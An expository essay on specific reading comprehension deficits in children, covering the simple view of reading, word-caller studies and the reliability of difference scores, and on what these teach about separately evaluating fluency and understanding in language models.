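# Reading fluency without comprehension, and what its diagnosis teaches AI evaluation

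## Fluent reading without understanding, in people and in language models

Some children read a paragraph aloud without error and at a good pace, but cannot then say what happened in it. Reading researchers call them poor comprehenders and say they have a specific comprehension deficit, which means they understand text poorly even though they recognise the words well enough. Gough and Tunmer's *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability* (1986) cites a description of the problem from 1845. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* notes that the deficit also occurs among adults who have reached higher education.

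Listeners can easily miss that a reader doesn't understand a text, because accurate reading aloud sounds like understanding. Psychologists therefore built tests that measure reading accuracy and comprehension separately, and over several decades they also learned how those tests mislead. People who evaluate language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have a similar problem. A language model's output is fluent if it is grammatical, well formed and suitable in style, whatever its content, so fluency alone doesn't show whether the model understands what the text is about.

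Decoding means turning written words into their spoken forms, or recognising them, whether or not the reader understands them. Gough and Tunmer consider its purest measure to be the ability to pronounce invented words such as "stenk", which no reader can have memorised. Reading fluency is accurate, quick reading aloud with suitable expression, and testers usually score it as words read correctly per minute. In *The simple view of reading and its broad types of reading difficulties*, Hoover (2023) defines reading comprehension as the ability to draw both literal and inferred meaning from print, and language comprehension as the same ability with speech. Because the ability is the same in both definitions, a researcher can measure comprehension separately from decoding by testing listening comprehension, which involves reading a passage to a child and asking the sort of questions that would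 follow a printed one.

### The simple view of reading

Gough and Tunmer wrote in the middle of a dispute over whether decoding is central to reading or a mere by-product of it. Opponents pointed to children who could pronounce any text and understood none of it. Gough and Tunmer answered that one should expect such children if reading comprehension (R) is the product of decoding (D) and language comprehension (C), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

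R = D × C

The simple view of reading multiplies decoding (D) by language comprehension (C) to get reading comprehension (R), so neither ability can make up for the absence of the other. An English speaker who can pronounce written Italian but knows no Italian has a high D but a C of 0, so their R is also 0. If the two abilities were added instead, that person would get some credit for reading Italian. The average five-year-old, by contrast, understands plenty of spoken language but cannot decode print. Rating each ability as high or low gives four kinds of reader.

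| Profile | D | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reader | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Poor comprehender | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Poor decoder (includes dyslexia) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Poor at both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The figures are illustrative, since real tests compare a reader with others of the same age or grade and have no absolute zero or one. But they show why a reading comprehension score is a poor diagnosis. The poor comprehender and the poor decoder both score 0.40 but need different help. Lessons that raise decoding by 0.2 would take the poor decoder to 0.60 but would not help the poor comprehender, who already decodes perfectly.

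In the studies that Hoover reviews, the two abilities together generally account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variation in reading comprehension. Support for multiplying them rather than adding them is weaker. Some studies find that the product improves the prediction and others do not, perhaps because few samples include people with almost no skill in one of the two, for whom a sum and a product give clearly different predictions.

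Hoover also corrects the usual diagram of the model, a two-by-two grid in which anyone good at both abilities counts as a good reader. The model multiplies the two abilities, so a child with 0.6 on each gets 0.36, the same as a child with 0.4 and 0.9. This may explain why 24 of the 183 poor readers that Catts and colleagues (2003) found in a sample of 604 second-graders had no marked weakness in either word recognition or language comprehension. Nineteen of those 24 were somewhat below average in both, and two mild weaknesses multiply into a larger one. Measurement error could also produce this pattern.

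Hyperlexia is an extreme form of the poor comprehender's profile. Gough and Tunmer used the word for all skilled decoders with weak comprehension, while Hoover reserves it for those in that group who read words remarkably well but understand language extremely poorly. Many such children teach themselves to read early and take an intense interest in letters. *Enhanced interest in letters and numbers in autistic children* reports that 84 per cent of hyperlexic people are autistic, and that 6 to 20 per cent of autistic children show the profile, depending on how strict the criteria are. Luo and Su (2023), in *Meta-linguistic awareness skills in Chinese-speaking children with hyperlexia*, describe a nine-year-old boy in Hong Kong who began reading at five without lessons. He read 140 of the 150 characters on a test for his grade, two standard deviations above the norm, yet he understood spoken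 sentences about as well as a child of five and a half. His difficulty was therefore with language, whether printed or spoken. Healy (1982) found a similar pattern in twelve hyperlexic children with an average age of 8.2 years, who understood text at the level of a child of 6.3 and speech at the level of a child of 6.0. They understood text about as well as speech, as the simple view predicts for anyone whose decoding (D) is close to 1.

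### Three levels of understanding a text

The simple view treats comprehension as one number and does not describe what a reader who understands a text has in mind. To describe this, the psychologist Walter Kintsch and his colleagues distinguished three levels at which a reader represents a text. Two sentences from Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* can illustrate these levels: "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log."

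The lowest level is the wording, for example that the turtle "sat" and did not "rest". The second level is the textbase, the set of propositions that the text states, here that a turtle was on a log and that a fish swam beneath that log. The textbase stays the same when the text is paraphrased. The third level is the situation model, a mental representation of the scene, in which the turtle is above the fish. The text does not state this, but most readers know it at once because they combine the text with what they know about logs, water and fish.

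A reader can have a correct textbase without an adequate situation model. Kintsch and Rawson give the example of someone who reads that heart valves open in one direction, like trapdoors. This reader may be able to repeat the sentences and say they were about valves, but still be unable to reason about how the heart works. A teacher who asked only for the main topic would not notice the problem.

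Experiments can measure the levels separately. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, analyse an experiment by Susan Zimny, who wrote 18 short texts about familiar events and asked people afterwards whether they had seen particular sentences. These were original sentences from the text, paraphrases, inferences that readers reliably draw, and new sentences that fitted the topic. Accepting originals more readily than paraphrases shows memory for the wording. Accepting paraphrases more readily than inferences shows memory for what the text stated, and accepting inferences more readily than new sentences shows memory for the situation. Zimny found memory for wording only in the test straight after reading. Memory for the stated propositions weakened over four days without disappearing, and memory for the situation stayed strong throughout. Forgetting rates vary with the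 material and the task, as Kintsch and colleagues point out, and in other settings people retain wording for a long time. Still, because the three kinds of memory changed differently over time for the same texts, the experiment is good evidence that readers hold more than one kind of information about what they read.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program repeats these steps to produce sentences and eventually pages.

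The probabilities come from training. Developers take a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. They compare the prediction with the token that followed and adjust the model's internal numbers a little to reduce the error. After this stage, called pretraining, they usually train the model further on more specific goals, such as giving answers that human raters prefer.

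Pretraining rewards correct form at every step, and models learn form readily. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, cite a model that learned from about as much language as a child hears. It chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 86 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for people. Models took longer to learn to make sense. When GPT-2, a model from 2019, continued the phrase "The meaning of life is", it wrote grammatically, but the subject of one sentence was "everything about being with people", which is hard to make sense of. Some models could also use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics. Current models rarely fail on anything so simple, but the older cases matter because they show that a system can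 get the form of a sentence right without grasping what follows from it.

Fluent output is weak evidence that a language model understands. Among people, fluency usually does indicate understanding, since those who decode text well tend to comprehend it well, and someone who talks at length and coherently about a subject tends to know something about it. Mahowald and colleagues argue that habits from human conversation mislead us about machines. People attributed intelligence even to Eliza, a very basic chatbot of the 1960s.

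Fluent output is still some evidence of understanding, though weak. Text contains a great deal of information about the world, and a model that predicts text well may have had to absorb much of it. The comparison with the poor comprehender is also limited, because the model has to choose words that form a coherent page, which takes more than reading aloud words that someone else chose, as the child does.

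### What would count as understanding

Researchers disagree about what a model would need in order to understand language, partly because they define "understand" differently. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, take the strictest position. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across, and understanding as recovering the intent behind an expression. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A system that learns only by predicting text is exposed to expressions but not to intents, so they argue it cannot learn the relation between the two.

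Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus is very good at finding statistical patterns but has never seen anything on land. In time it learns to predict one islander's replies, cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same emergency as a prompt, and it generated the response, "You're not going to get away with this!"

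A current chatbot gives sensible advice about the bear, which could count as evidence against the argument. One reply is that the argument concerns only systems that learn from form alone, while developers now also train models on human judgements and often on images. On that reading, the argument survives but doesn't apply to most models in use. The more basic disagreement is about how much of the world a system can reconstruct from patterns in text. Bender and Koller think it can reconstruct too little to understand language, and they predict that a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive test". Critics can fairly ask them to specify that test in advance.

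Mahowald and colleagues instead distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds. They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Its language areas respond when people read or listen but not when they do arithmetic or logic, and some patients who have lost nearly all their language can still play chess. *Large Language Models* (2023), which favours a pragmatic view of understanding, finds the distinction useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether models have separate internal mechanisms for the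 two competences.

Mahowald and colleagues judged models up to GPT-4 to have near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Later models reason far better, so the judgment about functional competence is out of date. The distinction is still useful to evaluators, because a high score on one competence is no substitute for a test of the other.

A related proposal is closer to Kintsch's levels. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) separate shallow understanding, which the brain's language system achieves from knowledge of how people use words, from deep understanding, which requires other brain systems to build models of the minds, objects and places described. Shallow processing is often enough for healthy adults. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many of them until they try to work out what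 it means. The evidence that the language system passes information to these other systems is strong for reasoning about other people's thoughts but thin for most other subjects. Casto and colleagues regard early language models such as GPT-2 as the clearest cases of shallow understanding. They allow that later models may understand more deeply, since even models that learn only from text can develop separate internal specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to tell from behaviour how deeply someone has understood.

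Others would say that success on demanding tasks is all there is to understanding. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine can count as thinking if a judge cannot tell it from a person in written conversation. Everyday practice supports this view, since a teacher credits a pupil with understanding because of what the pupil can do, without ever inspecting the pupil's situation model. The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 with the case of a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. Searle held that nothing in the room understands the answers, even though they are good.

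An evaluator does not need to settle that dispute, but does need to consider that a system may succeed on a task by using a shortcut. Defenders of the task view can accept this. A shortcut stops working when the tasks vary enough, so they would respond by choosing better tasks. Bender and Koller, who hold the opposing view, also want more sensitive tests.

### When a human test carries over to a model

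Any test of comprehension needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Comprehension is a construct, so researchers can't observe it directly and instead infer it from answers, retellings and reading times. Reading tests have a mixed record on construct validity. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* is named after the mistake of assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. Tests based on different theories of comprehension can depend on different mental processes, so a pupil with a good textbase and a poor situation model could pass one test and fail another. It is easy to make the same mistake with benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models.

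A further difficulty is that a reading test can be valid for people but not for language models. A method carries over to models only if an evaluator can apply it to a model and the result supports the same conclusion about the model as it would about a human reader.

Counting words read correctly per minute doesn't apply to text models. A text model receives tokens, so it has no print to turn into speech, and its speed depends largely on the hardware. In the simple view of reading, decoding (D) is in effect 1 for every such model, so the only question is about linguistic comprehension (C).

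Comprehension questions are easy to give to a language model, but the results are hard to interpret. When a child correctly answers questions about an unfamiliar passage, we naturally infer that the child understood it, because children have not memorized thousands of answer keys. A model's training data may have included the passage and its questions, and Mahowald and colleagues warn that scores on such material are highly inflated. A model can also learn a cue, such as that one sentence probably implies another if the two share many words, and then perform at chance when the cue is removed. Wrong answers need careful interpretation too, because irrelevant detail in a question can throw a model off where it would not trouble a person. Such an error may reflect the distraction and be weak evidence about whether the model can understand the passage. Every test designed for people relies on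 assumptions of this kind about the reader, which usually go unstated because they hold for nearly everyone who takes it. An evaluator has to identify these assumptions and check whether each one holds for the model.

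## Measuring fluency and comprehension as separate abilities

To show that someone reads fluently without understanding, a tester needs a fluency score that depends as little as possible on comprehension and a comprehension score that depends as little as possible on decoding. Ordinary reading uses both abilities, so testers have to change the task to measure each one separately.

### Isolating each ability

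Testers measure decoding by asking the child to read a list of unrelated words, so that no sentence helps with guessing, or a list of nonwords, which have no meaning. Nonwords measure decoding better because knowledge of language helps children read some real words. In *Understanding specific reading comprehension deficit*, Landi and Ryherd (2017) report that poor comprehenders are slower and less accurate than other children on rare words and words with irregular spellings, but do as well as others on words with a complicated sound structure. A list with many rare words could therefore make a poor comprehender look like a poor decoder.

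Speed matters as well as accuracy. Bishop, McDonald and colleagues (2009) point out in *Children Who Read Words Accurately Despite Language Impairment* that an untimed test can overrate children who read words correctly but slowly and laboriously. They used the Test of Word Reading Efficiency, a timed test of reading real words and nonwords.

In a typical fluency test, a child reads a passage aloud while the tester marks errors. A child who reads 120 words in a minute with 12 mistakes scores 108 words correct per minute. Large surveys often can't test children one at a time, so they use substitutes. In the German survey that Treutlein (2026) analysed in *Fluency Is Good, but Comprehension Is Better*, fifth-graders had two minutes to mark up to 51 sentences true or false. This task measures reading speed, but children must also understand a sentence to judge it, so the fluency score partly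 reflects comprehension.

Testers measure comprehension without decoding by reading to the child. *Investigating Reading Comprehension in Adolescents with Intellectual Disabilities* describes a typical set of tests, with several timed and untimed lists of words and nonwords for decoding and a listening test for language comprehension. It also cites a study of Norwegian-speaking children in which decoding and listening comprehension explained 96 per cent of the variation in reading comprehension, above the range of 50 to 90 per cent that Hoover reports for the field.

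Comparing reading comprehension with listening comprehension is fair only if the language in both tests is similarly difficult. Written language tends to have harder vocabulary and more complex sentences than speech, so a child may do better on a listening test simply because its language is easier. Spencer and Wagner (2018), in *The Comprehension Problems of Children With Poor Reading Comprehension Despite Adequate Decoding*, suggest using the same passages for both tests, with each of two groups reading the passages the other hears.

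### How well fluency predicts comprehension

The usual explanation for why fluency helps comprehension is that attention is limited. In *How Important Is Reading Fluency for Comprehension?* (2007), Walczyk and Griffith-Ross describe the theory that practice makes word recognition automatic, which leaves more attention for meaning.

Decoding and comprehension are strongly linked among beginning readers. *Differences in the Predictors of Reading Comprehension in First Graders* covers 392 children from low-income families and classifies a score as poor if it was more than one standard deviation below the group's mean. Comprehension was poor in 54.8 per cent of the poor decoders, 6.7 per cent of the average decoders and none of the good decoders. Even so, 18 of the 52 children with poor comprehension decoded at an average level, and 11 of those 18 had a weakness in listening comprehension or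 vocabulary.

Older pupils who understand little of what they read also tend to read aloud poorly. Hiebert (2022) reports on a national test of silent reading comprehension in which 36 per cent of American fourth-graders scored below the "basic" level. Researchers split a sample of these pupils into three bands. The top band read 108 words correctly per minute with 94 per cent accuracy, the middle band 95 with 92 per cent, and the bottom band 71 with 83 per cent. The researchers concluded that most pupils below the basic level had trouble with fluency and word reading, so fluent readers are not the typical case of poor comprehension.

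Slow, inaccurate reading thus predicts poor comprehension well, but fluent reading is a less reliable sign of good comprehension. One reason is that fluency is a poor measure of how well a child understands language. Walczyk and Griffith-Ross cite studies in which word-reading fluency was largely independent of listening comprehension.

Fluency should also become less informative as children get older, because most learn to decode and the remaining differences in comprehension depend more on language. *Language deficits in poor comprehenders* (2006) supports this. The study identified 57 poor comprehenders, 27 poor decoders and 98 typical readers in eighth grade, then examined their scores from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The poor comprehenders had been weak in language all along, and the poor decoders had been weak in phonological processing, the handling of speech sounds.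 The gaps in reading comprehension between the groups shifted from grade to grade, in line with the changing importance of decoding and language. A seven-year-old with weak language may therefore pass a reading comprehension test made of simple sentences but fail a harder test a few years later, even if their language ability has changed little relative to their classmates'.

Fluency generally concerns only the words, but expression is a partial exception, because a reader needs some idea of how a sentence is built to stress the right word or pause in the right place. *Imitated Prosodic Fluency Predicts Reading Comprehension Ability* reviews evidence that expressive reading predicts comprehension between the ages of six and nine, and extends the finding to high school. A test that counts only words per minute leaves out expression.

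Treutlein studied how well German fifth-graders solved math word problems and found that good comprehension could compensate for poor fluency, but not the other way round. This is plausible, since a slow reader who understands a problem can still solve it, while a fast reader who misunderstands it will do the wrong calculation.

### Were the "word callers" really fluent?

Many American teachers say they have taught "word callers", pupils who read fluently but don't understand what they read. Some cite this experience to argue against using timed reading aloud as a general measure of reading achievement. In 2003 Hamilton and Shinn tested whether the pupils teachers considered word callers fitted the description.

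Third-grade teachers were asked to name students they considered word callers and, for each one, a classmate they thought read just as fluently but understood the text. This gave two groups of 33. Every child read aloud for a words-per-minute score and took three comprehension tests. In one they chose the missing words in a passage, in another they answered questions aloud, and the third was a standard test of passage comprehension. If the teachers were right, the two groups would be equally fluent but differ in comprehension.

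The supposed word callers did understand less than their classmates, but they also read fewer words correctly per minute. The teachers had correctly noticed that these children understood little, but when predicting scores, they made their largest errors by overrating how well the children read aloud. The comparison is between group averages, so a few of the 33 could have been fluent readers with poor comprehension.

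Researchers looked for such children directly in larger studies. For *Myth and Reality of the Word Caller*, Meisinger, Bradley and colleagues (2009) tested 868 children in second and third grade and 202 in third and fifth grade. Word callers were rare in the early grades and more common towards the end of elementary school, which fits the growing importance of language. Teachers at every grade identified too many children as word callers. For *Teachers' Perceptions of Word Callers and Related Literacy Concepts*, the same team tested another 408 second-graders and questioned their 31 teachers. These teachers also identified too many children and used the term inconsistently, although they understood "reading fluency" and "reading comprehension" well enough. Knight-Teague, Vanderwood and Knight (2014) also found word callers among third- and fifth-graders who were learning English as an additional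 language.

Anyone who calls a reader fluent but uncomprehending is making two claims, and the teachers were wrong about fluency, which had seemed too obvious to check. Similarly, a critic who calls a language model's output fluent but empty may have shown that the content is wrong without measuring the fluency. In a language for which the model had little training text, its grammar may also be poor, and the failure would then be more general.

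### Choosing whom to call a poor comprehender

Researchers who study poor comprehenders have to decide how large the gap between decoding and comprehension must be, and how low the comprehension. Spencer and Wagner found four sets of criteria in use:

| What the researchers require | Whom the rule can let in |
|---|---|
| Comprehension well below decoding | An excellent decoder with average comprehension |
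| The same gap, and decoding in the normal range | A child at the top of the normal range in decoding whose comprehension is average |
| Comprehension well below both decoding and the level expected for the child's age, and decoding in the normal range | Only children who are behind for their age, by an amount that each study chooses |
| The same gap, decoding in the normal range, and comprehension below a fixed cut-off | Only children with low comprehension, as defined by the cut-off |

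Cain and Oakhill's 2006 study of seven- and eight-year-olds, which Spencer and Wagner describe as typical, used the age-based criterion. The children's word reading had to be between six months behind and twelve months ahead of their age, and their comprehension had to be at least a year behind both their age and their word reading. Few children meet these conditions, and the study had 23 in each group.

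Another approach uses regression to predict each child's comprehension from decoding, age and sometimes other abilities, then selects children who score far below the prediction. Suppose decoding and comprehension correlate at 0.70. A child one standard deviation above average in decoding would then be expected to score about 0.7 standard deviations above average in comprehension, so a small gap between the two is normal for good decoders. Simply subtracting one score from the other treats that gap as a sign of trouble. *A molecular-genetic and imaging-genetic approach to specific comprehension difficulties in children* used regression for this reason and selected children one standard deviation below the predicted score. But regression can also select an outstanding decoder who understands as well as most classmates, because that child's predicted score is so high.

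### What a comparison group can show

Suppose poor comprehenders have smaller vocabularies than classmates who decode equally well. Their smaller vocabularies may have caused their poor comprehension. But children learn many words from reading, so poor comprehension may instead have caused the smaller vocabularies. Comparing poor comprehenders with children of the same age can't show which caused the other.

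Researchers therefore add a comprehension-age match, a group of younger, normally developing children who understand text as well as the poor comprehenders do. If ten-year-old poor comprehenders have smaller vocabularies than eight-year-olds in the matched group, their level of comprehension can't account for the difference, and vocabulary becomes a more plausible cause. If the two groups have equal vocabularies, the result is ambiguous, because vocabulary could be a cause, a consequence, or another part of a general delay.

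In an experiment that Landi and Ryherd review, poor comprehenders told less well-structured stories than younger children with the same comprehension when given only a topic. But they did as well as the younger children when a sequence of pictures supplied the structure. Since both groups had the same comprehension, poor comprehension alone can't explain why the poor comprehenders had trouble structuring a story from a topic.

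Spencer and Wagner combined 86 studies of children aged four to twelve. They expressed each group difference as *d*, the number of standard deviations between the group averages. A negative *d* means that poor comprehenders did worse.

| Comparison | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, against typical readers | −2.78 | −3.01 to −2.54 |
| Oral language, against typical readers | −0.78 | −0.89 to −0.68 |
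| Oral language, against younger children matched on comprehension | 0.32 | −0.49 to 1.14 |

The oral language measures included vocabulary, grammar, storytelling and listening comprehension. The deficit of 0.78 is good evidence that poor comprehenders also have difficulty with spoken language. Spencer and colleagues had earlier found, in a statewide database of more than 425,000 pupils, that over 99 per cent of poor comprehenders also had weak vocabulary. However, most of the pupils attended schools in a programme for poor families, and vocabulary was the only language measure.

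The much larger deficit in reading comprehension is harder to interpret. The researchers selected the children for low comprehension scores, which guaranteed a large deficit. Some of those scores were low partly through bad luck on the day. On a test with a reliability of 0.85, children who average two standard deviations below the mean can be expected to average about 1.7 below it on a retest. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes any group selected for extreme scores on one test look less extreme on another. Spencer and Wagner acknowledge the problem and add that some of the children may have had an undetected decoding problem, because several studies checked accuracy but not speed. Their data also show signs that studies with small effects were less likely to be published.

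The comparison with matched younger children is the weakest part of the evidence, with only four studies covering 73 poor comprehenders and 68 younger children. Spencer and Wagner conclude that poor comprehenders' language development is delayed rather than abnormal. But the interval runs from a deficit of half a standard deviation to an advantage of more than one, so the data can't exclude a substantial difference in either direction. The direction of the average is also unclear. It is positive, which by the paper's convention favours the poor comprehenders, but Spencer and Wagner describe it as favouring the younger readers.

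A better way to avoid the selection problem is to choose children without looking at their reading comprehension. Bishop and colleagues did this with twins aged nine and ten. They picked 35 children who scored low on at least two of five spoken language measures but read words and nonwords at a normal speed, then compared their reading comprehension with that of other children. The selected children's comprehension was mildly to moderately impaired. Bad luck on a comprehension test can't explain this result, because the researchers didn't use the test to select the children.

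### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Spencer and Wagner cite older estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of seven- and eight-year-olds are poor comprehenders, and larger studies that found about 8 per cent among children aged nine to fourteen. Landi and Ryherd put the proportion at about 10 per cent of children and adults, and *Relations Between Executive Functions and Reading Comprehension* gives a range of 3 to 10 per cent of the school population.

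Much of this variation comes from the criteria. Decoding and comprehension both vary continuously, so no natural break separates poor comprehenders from other children. Some studies require comprehension below a cut-off between the 20th and 30th percentiles and decoding above a cut-off between the 40th and 50th. If the two scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.70, the strictest combination of those cut-offs selects about 2 per cent of a group of children, and the most lenient selects about 7 per cent of the same group.

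A pupil's classification also depends on the comparison population. *Teacher identification of reading difficulties among Arabic-speaking third graders in Israel* counted pupils as at risk if they scored one standard deviation below the sample average, because it did not use age norms. Under that rule, a pupil in a strong sample could be counted as at risk while an equally good reader in a weak sample was not. Different comprehension tests also often identify different children.

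### How reliable is the gap between two scores?

All the criteria for identifying poor comprehenders depend in some way on the gap between a reader's decoding and comprehension scores, and that gap is less reliable than either score. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than chance, so if a test has a reliability of 0.90, 10 per cent of the variation in its scores is due to chance.

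Take a decoding test with a reliability of 0.90 and a comprehension test with a reliability of 0.85, which correlate at 0.70. Put both on a scale where the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1. The variance of the difference between them is

1 + 1 − (2 × 0.70) = 0.60

The subtraction removes what the tests have in common, which is mostly real ability. It doesn't remove the chance errors, which are independent of each other and add up:

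0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25

That leaves 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 for real differences, so the reliability of the gap is 0.35 / 0.60, or 0.58. More than 40 per cent of the variation in the gap is noise, although both tests are good. The general formula, for two tests with equal variances, is

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

The more closely two tests correlate, the less reliable the gap between their scores becomes. For the same two tests, the gap would have a reliability of 0.75 if their correlation were 0.50, and 0.38 if it were 0.80.

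The uncertainty is large for an individual child. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, as in most IQ tests, the gap in this example has a standard error of 7.5 points. If a child scores 100 in decoding and 85 in comprehension, the measured gap is 15 points, but the 95 per cent range for the real gap is from almost zero to about 30 points.

Real tests can be worse. Many studies take both scores from the Neale Analysis of Reading Ability, in which a child reads short stories aloud and answers questions about them. Bishop and colleagues estimated the test's minimum reliability from how closely identical twins' scores agreed, and got 0.81 for accuracy and 0.69 for comprehension. If those minimums were the true values and the two scores correlated at 0.70, the reliability of the gap between them would be only 0.17. Group studies can tolerate this noise because errors average out over many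 children, but a diagnosis of one child should rest on more than one test of each ability.

The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator subtracts one benchmark score from another to show that a language model is better at form than at content. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, small differences between models in the gap between their two scores may be noise. Evaluators have an advantage over teachers here, because they can give a model thousands of questions and start afresh each time, so fatigue and practice don't affect the scores.

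Teachers can compare a decoding score of 100 with a comprehension score of 85 because both scores rank the child against others of the same age. Raw benchmark scores have no such common scale. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, reports that a small model, Pythia-1.4b, chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 82.4 per cent of the time and averaged 75.7 per cent on tests of physical common sense, keeping track of situations and spotting absurdities. The 6.7-point gap may mean that the model is better at form than at meaning, or only that the grammar questions were easier. Testing people on the same questions would help to show which.

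### Can one model have two separate scores?

Saldaña Ulloa wanted to test whether comprehension and production can fail separately in a language model. In people, brain damage can destroy reading and spare writing, or the reverse, which is strong evidence that the two depend on partly separate systems. But a language model uses a single mechanism for reading and writing, which produces next-token probabilities. Saldaña Ulloa tried to derive separate comprehension and production scores from those probabilities, and concluded that no valid test of this kind was possible.

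One could score a language model separately on comprehension and production using the words "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and not "is". The model passes on comprehension if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and on production if it writes "are" when it always picks the most probable token.

To pass on production, a model must give "are" a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary, including "is", so any model that passes on production also passes on comprehension. The result that would correspond to fluency without understanding, where a model writes the right form but doesn't prefer it to the wrong one, is therefore logically impossible. A model can still pass on comprehension and fail on production, for example if it prefers "are" to "is" but would rather write "in". Testing words that take up several tokens might avoid this problem,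 but a fair comparison then needs two forms with equal numbers of tokens. In a set of 50 pairs written for the purpose, only one had forms that were both several tokens long and equal in length for the models under test.

Saldaña Ulloa next tried to imitate brain damage by switching off one component of the model at a time and measuring how far the production and comprehension scores fell. If switching off a component lowered production far more than comprehension, that would suggest the abilities are separable. Comparing the two drops required a common scale, but a few components caused drops so large that they obscured the rest. In GPT-2, the largest drop in production was more than a hundred times the median. Every attempt to rescale the numbers produced an index that mostly tracked overall damage to the model. Ranking the components solved that problem, but two ranks could differ by at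 most 1 on the scale used. Among several hundred components, chance alone produced differences of up to 0.96, so no component could stand out.

That left the question of whether the two kinds of damage rise and fall together. They did, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.48 in three models, which looks like evidence of a shared ability. The definitions of the scores explain most of it. Let *a* be the logarithm of the probability of the right word, *b* that of the wrong word and *c* that of the model's favourite token:

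comprehension = *a* − *b*

production = *a* − *c*

Both scores contain *a*, so if switching off a component lowers *a* by 2 and changes nothing else, both scores fall by 2, whatever the component does. In Saldaña Ulloa's data, changes in *a* alone accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in damage to production and 57 per cent in damage to comprehension. Removing the shared term reduced the correlation to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance.

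Two scores calculated from the same next-token probabilities overlap by construction, so they can't show whether the abilities are separate. The abilities may still be separable inside the model. The experiments used small models that had only been pretrained. The logical point about production and comprehension holds for a model of any size, but the figures for damage might differ in larger ones.

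For reading comprehension, the more important limit is how the scores are defined. "Comprehension" here means preferring a correct form to an incorrect one, with no passage to understand, and Saldaña Ulloa makes no claim about understanding. Saldaña Ulloa leaves open whether a valid test could score longer generated text against a reference, which is close to what a comprehension test does. Suppose a model reads Kintsch and Rawson's two sentences about the turtle on the log and the fish beneath it, and someone asks where the fish was. "The fish swam above the turtle" is grammatical but wrong, while "Fish under turtle" is clumsy but right. An evaluator scores the grammar by the rules of English and the content by the passage, so a model can pass on grammar and fail on content.

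An evaluator has to judge the language and the content of a model's answer separately, since a well-written answer may seem more accurate than it is. One rater could judge the language without seeing the passage the answer is about, while another checks the content against a list of facts and ignores the wording. The evaluator can then give the model separate scores for fluent output and for content, much as a reading test does for a child.

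### Models that have to decode

A text model has no print to decode, but a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can receive a word as a picture. It then has to decode the word, and it can fail. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused this kind of failure.

The researchers borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the part of the brain that responds to written words. They showed the model Qwen2-VL-72B pictures of words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and ranked its units by how much more strongly they responded to words. They then switched off units from the top of the ranking until the model's accuracy at telling pictures of real words from pictures of invented ones fell below 65 per cent. They chose that threshold because it is one standard deviation below the human average. By then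 they had switched off 6.89 per cent of the units in the layers they examined.

The damaged model still did well on twelve visual puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests, and on a test that asks which of two pictures matches a sentence. Switching off the same number of random units harmed visual reasoning as much as reading. The model received the sentences in the comprehension test as text, not images, so it didn't have to recognise printed words, which makes the test a counterpart to listening comprehension. Evaluators could extend the method to whole passages by asking a model the same questions about a passage given as text and as an image. Any drop in the score with the image would measure how much having to decode the print hurt the model's performance.

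Honarmand and colleagues produced the profile of a poor decoder with intact comprehension. Their result shows that a model can lose the ability to recognise printed words and still comprehend sentences. It doesn't establish that the poor comprehender's profile, in which comprehension breaks down but word recognition remains intact, can also occur in a model. To show that, someone would have to find units whose loss had the opposite effect. Twelve puzzles are also too few to detect a small loss of reasoning.

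Another way to look for the reverse of the poor comprehender's profile is to test whether models that handle meaning well also know how print maps onto sound. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) wrote 137 questions on English and 135 on Kiswahili for *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, drawing on school curricula and teaching materials. They wanted to find out whether models could help teachers produce texts for beginners, which may use only the letters and sounds a class has already learned. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in the Kiswahili word *fedha* (the answer is one). Others cover grammar, vocabulary and usage.

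The best models answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly in both languages. Small models did much worse, especially in Kiswahili. The two best models small enough to run on a phone or tablet scored 91.7 and 73.0 per cent in English but 51.9 and 40.7 per cent in Kiswahili. All the questions were in English, so misunderstanding Kiswahili instructions can't explain the difference.

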